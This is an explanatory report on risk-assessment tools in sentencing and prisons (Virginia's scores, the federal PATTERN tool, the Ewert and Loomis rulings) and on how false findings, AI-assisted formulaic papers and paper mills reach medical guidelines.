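In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to study whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail, so judges could give them other sanctions. The Commission tested the tool unusually thoroughly, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Pilots began in 1997, and the National Center for State Courts evaluated them independently. The Commission ran its own validation study in 2001 and extended the tool statewide in July 2002.

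*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how developers built the score from a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had avoided custody or recently left it. They looked for factors associated with a new felony conviction within three years, and chose the type of offence, any additional offences, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added only nine. The original cut-off was 35 points out of 71, so being under 30 supplied more than a third of the points needed to reach it. The Commission raised the cut-off to 38 in 2004.

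Some of these factors are contentious because they involve no wrongdoing. The factors also affect racial groups differently, although the score never included race. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores.

After a new study between 2010 and 2012, the Commission replaced the tool with two, one for drug offenses and one for larceny and fraud, because separate tools predicted better. The new versions leave out socioeconomic markers, so having a job or a spouse no longer affects the score. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the switch changed incarceration, reoffending or racial disparities.

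### A recommendation without a cost

The score applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whose guideline range calls for prison or jail. It excludes anyone with a violent conviction, a mandatory minimum sentence or a conviction for selling large amounts of cocaine. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points and, if the total is low enough, ticks a box on the cover sheet that recommends "alternative punishment". This can mean probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges can look up the points, but the worksheet doesn't show how many people with that score reoffend.

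Judges must give a written justification when they depart from the guidelines. For a low-risk offender, however, both the ordinary range and the alternative count as following them, so a judge can ignore the tick without explaining why. The tick does make leniency easier to justify. The table shows the results for fiscal year 2025.

| Offence | Eligible cases with a completed form | Given an alternative, as recommended | Sentenced in the ordinary range | Counted as following the guidelines |
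|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 3,111 | 25.1% | 63.4% | 88.5% |
| Fraud | 379 | 34.0% | 55.2% | 89.2% |
| Larceny | 735 | 15.8% | 71.7% | 87.5% |
| All | 4,225 | 24.3% | 64.1% | 88.4% |

Judges accepted the score less often than the 88% rate of agreement suggests. Of these offenders, 49% were recommended for an alternative, and judges gave one to only 49.3% of that group. In about a third of those cases, the sentence included jail instead of prison.

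Judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders before 2002 and 33% afterwards, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). So the policy didn't necessarily work, even though the share who received a recommended alternative (24%) was close to the legislature's original target of 25%.

### Effects on sentences and reoffending

To estimate the score's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders before and after July 2002 and subtracted the change among other felony offenders over the same period, to remove trends that affected both groups. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the final version of their study gives these estimates, based on 64,675 cases. The confidence intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

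| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to prison or jail | +1.0 percentage point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

Before the change, about 19% of eligible offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, so these results leave room for only a very small improvement. The appendix reports estimates for 18 combinations of sample, time period and measure of reoffending. Only two are statistically significant, and both point to slightly more reoffending. Simulations had raised hopes of a much larger improvement. One by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm making bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

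Judges paid attention to the score, at least at first. In the first two years, offenders just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were almost two months longer. As in comparisons around a treatment threshold, the recommendation itself probably caused these differences.

The total stayed flat, apparently because judges treated a missing recommendation as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had meant the score only to keep people out of custody, but some offenders got longer sentences because of it.

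### Weak predictions and different aims

Moving jail and prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime even if the total time served stays the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that custody made high-risk people more dangerous, which could have cancelled the reduction. Offenders just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, presumably in part because more of them were locked up.

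Weak prediction is a better explanation. The score's AUC was 0.579, compared with 0.65 for the federal criminal history score. Stevenson and Doleac built an alternative score with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Even with exact ages, fuller criminal records and race, its AUC was only 0.591, so the simple points system was not the main problem. The offenders were all convicted of fairly similar nonviolent crimes, which makes them hard to rank.

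Even so, the score contained useful information. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that, among people on the borderline of a prison sentence, 27% of the highest-scoring third would face a new felony charge within a year if free, compared with 14% of the lowest-scoring third. Because nobody can observe what prisoners would have done outside, the estimates come from comparing people just above and just below the guidelines' threshold for recommending prison.

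Judges also had aims other than preventing crime. Offenders under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac accounted for their own, better estimate of risk, which suggests that judges weren't correcting errors in the score. Judges may have noticed something about young defendants that isn't in any record, but they more likely considered them less blameworthy, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

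This leniency limits what the score can achieve, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Incarceration among eligible offenders would have fallen by 19 percentage points if every low-risk offender had avoided custody, or by 7 points if those bound for prison had spent a year in jail instead. But the chance of incarceration for people under 23 would have risen by 8 to 16 points relative to older offenders, depending on the assumptions, compared with an actual relative increase of about 4 points. The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) describes this as a trade-off between less incarceration and harsher treatment of the young.

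A judge who gives probation to a 20-year-old with a high score may accept that the defendant is likely to reoffend. Better data could make predictions more accurate but wouldn't change that judge's mind. If lawmakers agree that youth should count in a defendant's favour, they could take age out of the score and accept less accurate predictions, as the original federal Sentencing Commission did. If they disagree, they need to say so in the law. When the score just adds 13 points for being under 30, each judge has to decide alone whether youth should count in the defendant's favour.

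### Discretion without mercy

Some departures from the score are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in the racial gap statewide after 2002, although their estimates can't rule out a relative increase of about 13% in Black defendants' sentences. In their 2019 draft, they found a relative increase of 17% among the judges who responded most to the score. Five of their six methods of identifying those judges gave a statistically significant increase in sentence length, but the result may not apply to other judges.

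Evidence from outside Virginia also suggests that risk scores can put Black or poor defendants at a disadvantage when officials have discretion over how to use them. The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. In an experiment with 340 judges, described in Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making*, judges without risk information were less likely to jail a relatively poor defendant than a richer one (45.8% against 59.5%), but judges with risk information were more likely to jail the poorer defendant. The judges may have seen poverty as an excuse when they thought about blame and as a sign of danger when they thought about risk.

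Virginia's judges also disagree about whether to use the score at all. In a survey, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and 38% said they relied mainly on their experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, likewise found that judges' attitudes were divided and their use of the score varied widely. A low-risk offender's chance of diversion depended heavily on the judge, ranging from about 20% with the strictest to almost 70% with the most lenient. A lack of treatment programmes or other alternatives may explain low diversion in some counties, but diversion was also low in many of the most populous ones.

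Judges used the score less after the first few years. They diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk offenders at first but only 35% to 40% in the years before 2017. The rate was 49.3% in 2025, which suggests that use has since recovered, although the tools are now different.

Career concerns may also affect how judges use risk scores. Virginia's legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has more to lose than one who jails someone harmless. In Kentucky, where voters elect judges, a 2011 law made release without a cash deposit the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants awaiting trial. Full compliance would have raised their release rate by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by four points and soon fell back. In New Jersey, jail populations dropped sharply after the state adopted a risk score as part of a wider bail reform.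 Its judges were appointed by governors who supported the reform. Stevenson and Doleac think this method of appointment may have helped, though the other changes could also explain the drop.

### The sex-offender score

Virginia introduced a second score in July 2001, this time to allow longer sentences. The Commission built it from the records of 579 sex offenders to predict rearrest for another sex offence or crime against a person within five years. A high score raises the top of the guideline range and leaves the bottom and midpoint alone. If the ordinary range ended at ten years, the new limits would be:

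| Score | Increase in the top of the range | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 28 | None | 10 years |
| 28 to 33 | 50% | 15 years |
| 34 to 43 | 100% | 20 years |
| 44 or more | 300% | 40 years |

A score of 28 or more also means that the guidelines always recommend prison.

This score is harder to reconcile with the usual justification for using risk in sentencing. *Assessing Risk* describes a theory by the legal scholar Norval Morris in which blame sets the maximum punishment and risk can matter only below that limit. The nonviolent score fits this theory because its only formal effect is to recommend less punishment. But under the same theory, a prediction can't justify a forty-year sentence for someone who deserves at most ten. Defenders could reply that the top of the ordinary range never marked the most a person deserved.

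For people convicted of rape, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that sentence length fell by about 24% and the incarceration rate by 5 percentage points. There were few cases, and the results were weaker and not statistically significant with three years of data instead of five. Offenders just above the first cut-off received longer sentences than those just below it, so the overall drop must have come from leniency towards people with low scores.

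Their explanation is that a low score protects the judge. If a lenient sentence goes wrong, the judge can point to an official second opinion, and several judges told them they thought this way. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that sentences for other sexual assaults rose. The guidelines for those offences had also raised the bottom of the range for high scorers, which made leniency riskier for judges.

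Judges now rarely impose sentences in the part of the guidelines range that the risk score adds. In fiscal year 2025, the score raised the upper limit for 133 people convicted of rape or sexual assault. Judges sentenced eight of them within the added part and ten above the raised limit.

### What accuracy tests miss

The Commission's validation studies could show whether high scorers reoffended more often than low scorers, but not that judges would treat a missing recommendation as a warning, refuse to punish offenders more harshly for being young, or use a low score to protect themselves from political criticism. A more accurate score might even have widened the disagreement over young offenders by giving age more weight.

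The Commission could have used the pilots to try to find this out before 2002. Stevenson and Doleac later examined the pilot circuits and found broadly the same pattern as in the rest of the state. Six circuits might have been too few for precise estimates at the time, but the Commission could have introduced the score in the remaining circuits in random order and compared sentences and reoffending as it went.

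## Compulsory revalidation and court review: prison risk tools

Virginia replaced its first risk score about ten years after launching it statewide. Congress set a much stricter timetable for reviewing the federal prison risk tool. According to the Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, the First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review, validate and publish the tool every year. The reviews have exposed serious errors. They have also documented the same racial disparities several times, but those findings have not led to a new formula. The last review came out in August 2024.

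### What the score does

The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), gives every prisoner one score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. General reoffending means any arrest or return to federal prison within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. The points come from up to 15 items, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses, and differ for men and women.

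Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they take part in programmes. The credits bring forward their supervised release or their move to home confinement or a halfway house. Prisoners with a minimum or low risk level on both scores can earn 15 days instead. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress. In practice, prisoners earn credits as long as they don't refuse recommended programmes, even if no places are available.

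Take a man of 33 with eight criminal history points, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no history of violence, escapes or misconduct in prison. The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives him these points:

| Item | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
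| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 9 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 19 |
| Risk level | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 24) |

His general score puts him in the higher-risk group. If he completes residential drug treatment, his score drops four points to 39, which is low risk. He then no longer needs the warden's approval, and he can earn 50% more credit if his risk level doesn't rise between assessments. Turning 41 would have lowered his score by seven points.

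Prisoners who finish treatment and courses may be more motivated than those who don't, so the points for these programmes are not evidence that the programmes reduce crime. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, 35.5% of those whose general risk level had fallen in prison reoffended, compared with 47.4% of those whose level stayed the same. This difference supports updating the scores, but almost a third of the average drop in men's general scores came from ageing.

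### Errors behind the first versions

The developers used boosted regression, a machine-learning method that combines many small models, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on data about people released between 2009 and 2013. After public comments, they dropped two items that critics thought would widen racial disparities. The Federal Bureau of Prisons began using the resulting tool, version 1.2, in January 2020.

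Later that year the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to review the tool. They went through the developers' data and code. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes several of the mistakes they found:

- The item for completed programmes counted people who had taken part without finishing.
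- Each day in a prison industry job counted as a separate completed work programme.
- The misconduct items included incidents from outside the ten-year window.
- The published scoring instructions contained typing errors in points and thresholds.

When the reviewers corrected the data, the weights changed for 37 of the 60 possible answers. They applied provisional new weights to everyone in custody in November 2020, and about one prisoner in ten got a different risk level. Just over 4% moved between the lower-risk and higher-risk groups, which would have changed the credits they could earn.

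Prison staff had made further errors when filling in the forms by hand. For more than 20% of prisoners, the recorded risk level differed from the one a computer program calculated from the Bureau's records. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

The tool's AUC did not reveal these mistakes because the developers had coded their test data in the same faulty way as their training data. The AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.78 or 0.79 across the four scores in version 1.2, and from 0.75 to 0.79 in the rebuilt version 1.3. As at Duke, finding the mistakes required going back to the original data.

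The department published the errors in January 2021 and a rebuilt version with corrected weights that December, and adopted it in April 2022. In the meantime, the Bureau corrected the typing errors and reassessed 1,745 people, but it kept using weights that it knew came from faulty data. The version the reviewers test still differs slightly from the one the Bureau uses. The reviewers' version gives no credit to prisoners on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course, but the Bureau counts them as enrolled, which lowers a woman's general score by three points.

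### Equal AUC, unequal predictions

A score can rank people equally well in two groups and still overestimate the risk in one of them. Suppose that developers fit a simple score to two groups of 200 people:

| Group | Score | People | Reoffended | Score's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 100 | 40 | 30% |
| A | High | 100 | 80 | 70% |
| B | Low | 100 | 20 | 30% |
| B | High | 100 | 60 | 70% |

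Each group contains 9,600 possible pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't. In both groups, the score ranks 4,800 pairs correctly and 800 wrongly, and the other 4,000 are ties. If each tie counts as half a correct ranking, the AUC is 0.71 in each group. But the score overestimates risk by ten percentage points for everyone in group B and underestimates it by ten for everyone in group A.

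The results are similar for PATTERN's general score for women. The AUC was nearly the same for White women (0.775) and Black women (0.783) released in 2019, but White women reoffended more often than Black women in the same risk group. The rates were 27% for White women and 19% for Black women in the lower-risk group, and 63% and 54% in the higher-risk group.

The reviewers measured this more precisely with a regression that compares people with the same score. The next table gives the percentage-point difference in general reoffending between each group and White people of the same sex. A negative number means the score overpredicts for that group relative to White people.

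| | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 (not significant) | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

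The row for Black men is the best argument for compulsory revalidation. A single test before adoption would have found no significant problem, but the gap grew in each later group. Changes in arrest patterns may explain part of that growth, but they can't fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the data used to build the tool.

These averages also understate the effect on credits, because the gaps are widest in the middle of the scale, where the threshold between low and medium risk lies. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 who scored at the threshold, about 54% of White women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

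The violent score, by contrast, underpredicts rearrest for Black men, whose rate of violent rearrest in 2019 was about five points higher than that of White men with the same score. Both results depend on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, the general score overpredicts Black people's reoffending by more than the table shows, and the violent score underpredicts it by less. For Native Americans, part of the problem may be missing data, because tribal authorities reportedly didn't have to submit arrest records to the national system until recently.

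### What the department changed

In April 2022 the attorney general raised the threshold between low and medium risk on the general scores, from 35 points to 39 for women. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), this made more people eligible for the extra credits and narrowed most racial gaps in eligibility. The change did not correct overprediction, as the department acknowledged, because Black and White women with the same score still have different risks.

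The department has discussed deeper changes but not made them. In 2022 it consulted eight outside experts and held two sessions with researchers and advocacy groups, whose suggestions included measuring convictions instead of arrests. The Bureau began working on conviction data with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, but a year later the reviewers couldn't say when the data would be ready. Version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026, according to GAO.

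One obstacle is disagreement about what makes a score fair. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that a commercial score called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Their main evidence was that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to have been rated high-risk than White defendants who didn't reoffend. Other researchers replied that Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at similar rates. Statisticians have since shown that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards.

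The National Institute of Justice cites this result when it explains why PATTERN's disparities are hard to fix. The result rules out meeting both standards at once, but it doesn't make overprediction unavoidable, because a score could still be well calibrated for every group if its designers accepted unequal error rates. The conflict is an especially weak excuse for the scores of Black women, who in 2019 reoffended less often than White women (26.6% against 34.2%) yet had a slightly higher average general score.

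In practice, an acceptable adjustment is hard to find. The reviewers calculated that taking about 6 points off Black women's scores and adding about 16 to Native American women's would equalise the predictions. That would amount to a race term like the one in the old kidney equation. Courts would probably be hostile to it, and many Native American women would lose credits. Better data would be less divisive, if it works.

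### Who reviews the tool, and the missing fifth review

Hester and Labrecque work under contract to the agency that commissioned the tool. They did not build the original and they reported its faults openly, but they led the rebuilding of version 1.3 and have been checking their own work since then. The Justice Department's library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (2023), a journal article by Labrecque, Hester and a colleague, as the first external validation of PATTERN, though it was external only in that they were not the first developers.

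Publication partly makes up for this. The 2024 review reports how many people in each group did and didn't reoffend at every risk level, so anyone can recalculate the main results. Michigan's prison system, by contrast, announced that a new classification system would predict violence about 30% more accurately, but didn't explain how it had calculated that figure, as Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. It planned to start testing the system, which uses technology from a nonprofit, on December 1, 2026. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% improvement could mean 0.78, or only 0.63 if the 30% applies to the margin above guessing, which scores 0.50.

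The annual reviews have fallen behind schedule. The four so far appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. In January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, included nothing newer on PATTERN, and no fifth review seems to have appeared since. A separate duty to report to Congress on the act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it. The Bureau still uses the tool, as its policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) shows. In September the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up an office to oversee time credits and compliance with the act, but the announcement doesn't mention revalidation.

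All four published reviews of PATTERN used people released before the Bureau started scoring anyone, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their scores from old records. The fifth review matters because it covers the next group, released between October 2019 and September 2020, which includes the first prisoners who had real scores and may have earned extra credits because of them. Their three-year follow-up ended in September 2023. The pandemic will make the results harder to interpret, but until someone publishes them, there is no official test of PATTERN's accuracy on people whose release it could affect.

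### Ewert v. Canada: a duty to check

Prisoners can also go to court. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate.

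In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Ewert v. Canada* that the service had breached this duty. The service had known for years that such tools might be culturally biased, and had stopped using some others for that reason, but it had not checked these five. Ewert didn't have to prove that his scores were wrong, but the court rejected his constitutional claims, partly because he had not shown that the tools were useless for protecting the public. Two of the nine judges disagreed about the breach because they read the duty as covering facts in an offender's file, not the tools used to interpret them.

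The court declared that the service had broken the law. At a minimum, the service had to study whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the results it might have to change them or stop using them. The court set no deadline and didn't ban the tools in the meantime.

### State v. Loomis: a duty to warn

The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar gap in the evidence in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret, so Loomis could check his answers but not how they were weighted. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

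The court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis*, noting that the judge had other reasons for it. It allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores
- the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals
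- some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders as higher-risk too often
- nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population
- the developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Canadian court treated missing validation as a breach that the prison service had to fix, while the Wisconsin court required only that judges be warned about it. A warning is easy to add and takes effect immediately, but Wisconsin could comply without ever testing COMPAS on its own defendants. The warning also doesn't help a judge correct a score, because it doesn't give the size or direction of the error. Some Virginia judges ignored the state's risk scores and others followed them closely, and a general warning may only add to that variation.

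The court in *Ewert* asked for the right evidence, but only about five tools. These did not include the Custody Rating Scale, which Canada's prison service uses to help set a new prisoner's security level. In 2022 the country's auditor general reported that the service was placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other offenders. That gap alone doesn't prove that the scale overpredicts their risk. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later behavior of prisoners who had the same score but came from different groups, as the American reviewers did with PATTERN.

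## How unreliable findings reach guidelines, and what replication catches

The reviewers of PATTERN had only one tool to check, and they had all of its developers' data. A medical guideline panel may have to judge hundreds of published findings without seeing the data behind any of them. Some of those findings will be flukes, and the number of flukes depends heavily on how many factors researchers tried.

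### How many findings are false

Suppose researchers test 10,000 factors for a link with a disease, and 100 of them really have one. If the studies have 80% power, they detect 80% of the real links, or 80. At the usual threshold for significance (p below 0.05), 5% of the 9,900 unrelated factors also pass by chance, which adds 495 false findings. Only 80 of the 575 findings, or 14%, are true.

If other researchers repeat all 575 tests on new people, about 64 real factors and 25 false ones pass again, so 72% of the surviving findings are true. Requiring the link to point in the same direction both times removes about half of the remaining false findings and raises the share to 84%.

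Replication only works if the second study doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the second team uses the same data, the same chance patterns are there, so all 495 false findings pass again and the share of findings that are true stays at 14%.

Replication also fails to catch a bias that both studies share. Suppose a panel wants to tell people to change a factor, so it needs factors that cause the disease. Suppose also that 200 of the 9,900 factors that aren't causes are linked to the disease only through confounding. These pass the tests as often as real causes do, so about 128 of them survive both studies, twice as many as the 64 real causes that do. Confounding may be why 15 studies agreed that hormone therapy protected women's hearts.

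Researchers can also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by that number, which gives a threshold of 0.000005 here. False discovery rate (FDR) correction is less strict and is designed to keep false findings to 5% of those accepted, on average. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the 10,000 factors.

| Rule for accepting a factor | Real factors accepted | False factors accepted | Share that are real |
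|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 in one study | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| p below 0.05 in two independent studies | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| FDR correction in one study | 11 | 0.6 | 95% |
| Bonferroni correction in one study | 4 | 0.05 | 99% |

Correction removes almost all the flukes, but it also removes most of the real factors unless the studies are larger. Finding 80 of the real factors under the Bonferroni threshold would take about 3.7 times as many participants. Correction doesn't address confounding, and it requires knowing how many tests the researchers ran.

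### One survey, hundreds of papers

Nobody knows that number for the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES. This US government survey interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. The latest round has more than 700 variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by early October. Free software can extract the data and run the tests, and Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools now help write the papers.

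Depression was the condition studied most often. In 28 papers, researchers reported significant links between depression and factors such as blood cadmium, muscle mass and dietary vitamin C. None of them corrected for multiple tests. Twenty-eight teams testing one factor each will produce as many flukes as one team testing 28, though a team that tested only one factor might see no need for a correction. When Suchak and colleagues applied a false discovery rate correction to all 28 results together, 13 remained significant. They didn't apply the correction to the other 313 papers.

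Suchak and colleagues arrived at 13 by using a strict version of the correction, which allows for correlated factors. The more common version would have kept all 28, because it accepts every result when all the p-values are below 0.05, and the review included only significant results. Neither version can account for tests that researchers ran but never published. Twelve of the 13 had p-values below 0.001, so they would probably still pass the correction if many unpublished tests were included.

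They still may not be risk factors, because NHANES examines each person only once and so generally can't show whether low muscle mass came before or after the depression.

Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two of the others linked it to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Ten survey rounds give researchers 55 unbroken runs of one or more rounds to choose from. Trying them all gives a fluke many more chances to appear, although the runs overlap and so don't amount to 55 separate tests. There can be good reasons to leave years out, and Suchak and colleagues don't allege misconduct in any particular paper.

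Repeated papers can make a weak finding look replicated. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) reports 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor and outcome as at least one other, in nearly the same population. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Three other papers linked low vitamin D to depression, but the link disappeared when a fourth team adjusted for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful one had two. A panel that counted papers would side with the three, even though all four used the same survey.

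Journals' plagiarism software is unlikely to catch these repeats. Maupin and colleagues asked language models to rewrite published NHANES papers and altered the numbers slightly, spending about two hours on each fake. They ran three of the fakes through a leading plagiarism checker, and none crossed the usual warning level for copying from a single source.

### The same pattern in other data sets

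Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for similar surges in papers using 36 health and biomedical data sets. They fitted a trend to the number of papers published from 2014 to 2022 and compared its forecast with the number published afterwards. The counts were well above the forecast for nine data sets, including NHANES, UK Biobank and the FDA's database of suspected drug side effects. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these nine data sets in 2025, about 11,577 more than the trend predicted.

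Some of the excess over the forecast may be legitimate research attracted by the new data UK Biobank has released over the years. Spick and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell organised fraud from individuals working quickly with AI. But titles became more uniform too. Among papers using a US mortality database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

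The side-effect database is probably the most worrying of the nine. Reports to it are voluntary, so it can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A false alarm could lead patients to stop taking a drug they need.

Genetics had a similar glut of findings that nobody could reproduce. Spick and colleagues credit its recovery to much stricter significance thresholds, pooled studies, reporting standards and plans registered in advance. The usual threshold is now 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Geneticists could agree on it because they can estimate how many independent variants a genome contains. No comparable estimate exists for the number of ways to combine diets, blood tests, diseases and age groups.

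### Paper mills and the guidelines that cite them

Some unreliable papers come from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts, often with fabricated data, and sell them or places on their author lists. In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (2026), Leslie McIntosh followed nearly 2,000 publications associated with the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. The network was an authorship-for-sale scheme and not a real group of scientists, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

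| Cited in | Publications | Share of all, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 12 | 0.6% |
| Policy documents | 57 | 3% |
| Patents | 480 | 24% |

These counts don't show what the citations were for. A guideline can cite a paper to support a recommendation, to give background or to explain why the evidence is weak. A study's results may also be sound even if someone bought a place on its author list. The 12 papers therefore show that such work gets past the filters, but not that any recommendation is wrong. More than 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced continued to publish after the exposure in 2022.

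### How panels filter evidence

A well-run guideline panel starts from a systematic review. The reviewers write down in advance what they are looking for, search databases for every relevant study, assess each for risk of bias and, where possible, pool the results in a meta-analysis. This stops a panel from picking only the studies it likes, but a thorough search also finds mass-produced studies.

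Many panels then rate the evidence with a system called GRADE. For each outcome, such as heart attacks, they rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. When the question is whether a treatment works, randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Panels lower the rating for any of five problems:

- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with each other
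- patients or outcomes that differ from those the panel cares about
- estimates too imprecise to be useful
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.

A guideline panel can raise the rating of observational studies if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The panel then makes a strong or weak recommendation, taking into account benefits, harms, costs and what patients value.

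Under these rules, a single NHANES paper linking vitamin D to depression would start with a low rating and probably drop to very low, which should prevent a strong recommendation to take supplements. When the question is who is at risk, observational studies that follow people over time can start with a high rating, because prediction doesn't need random assignment. A panel that used that high rating to justify changing the risk factor would repeat the mistake made with extra heartbeats.

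Reviewers can assess risk scores with a checklist called PROBAST, which covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They check, among other things, whether the developers had enough people with the outcome, how they handled missing data, and whether they allowed for overfitting and measured calibration. Most new scores would do badly on that last point. A newer version of the checklist covers machine learning.

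### What gets past the filters

GRADE and PROBAST assess how well researchers designed and analysed a study, and both largely assume that the study happened. A fabricated trial can report perfect randomisation and complete follow-up, so it starts at high certainty and the panel has no obvious reason to lower the rating.

One such trial can change a pooled result. In this invented example, a risk ratio below 1 favours the treatment:

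| | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three genuine trials, combined | 1.00 | 0.79–1.27 |
| One fabricated trial | 0.50 | 0.37–0.67 |
| All four, pooled | 0.76 | 0.64–0.92 |

A useless treatment now appears to cut risk by 24%. An alert panel would notice that one trial disagrees with the rest, but would struggle much more to detect a forger who invented a modest benefit that everyone expected.

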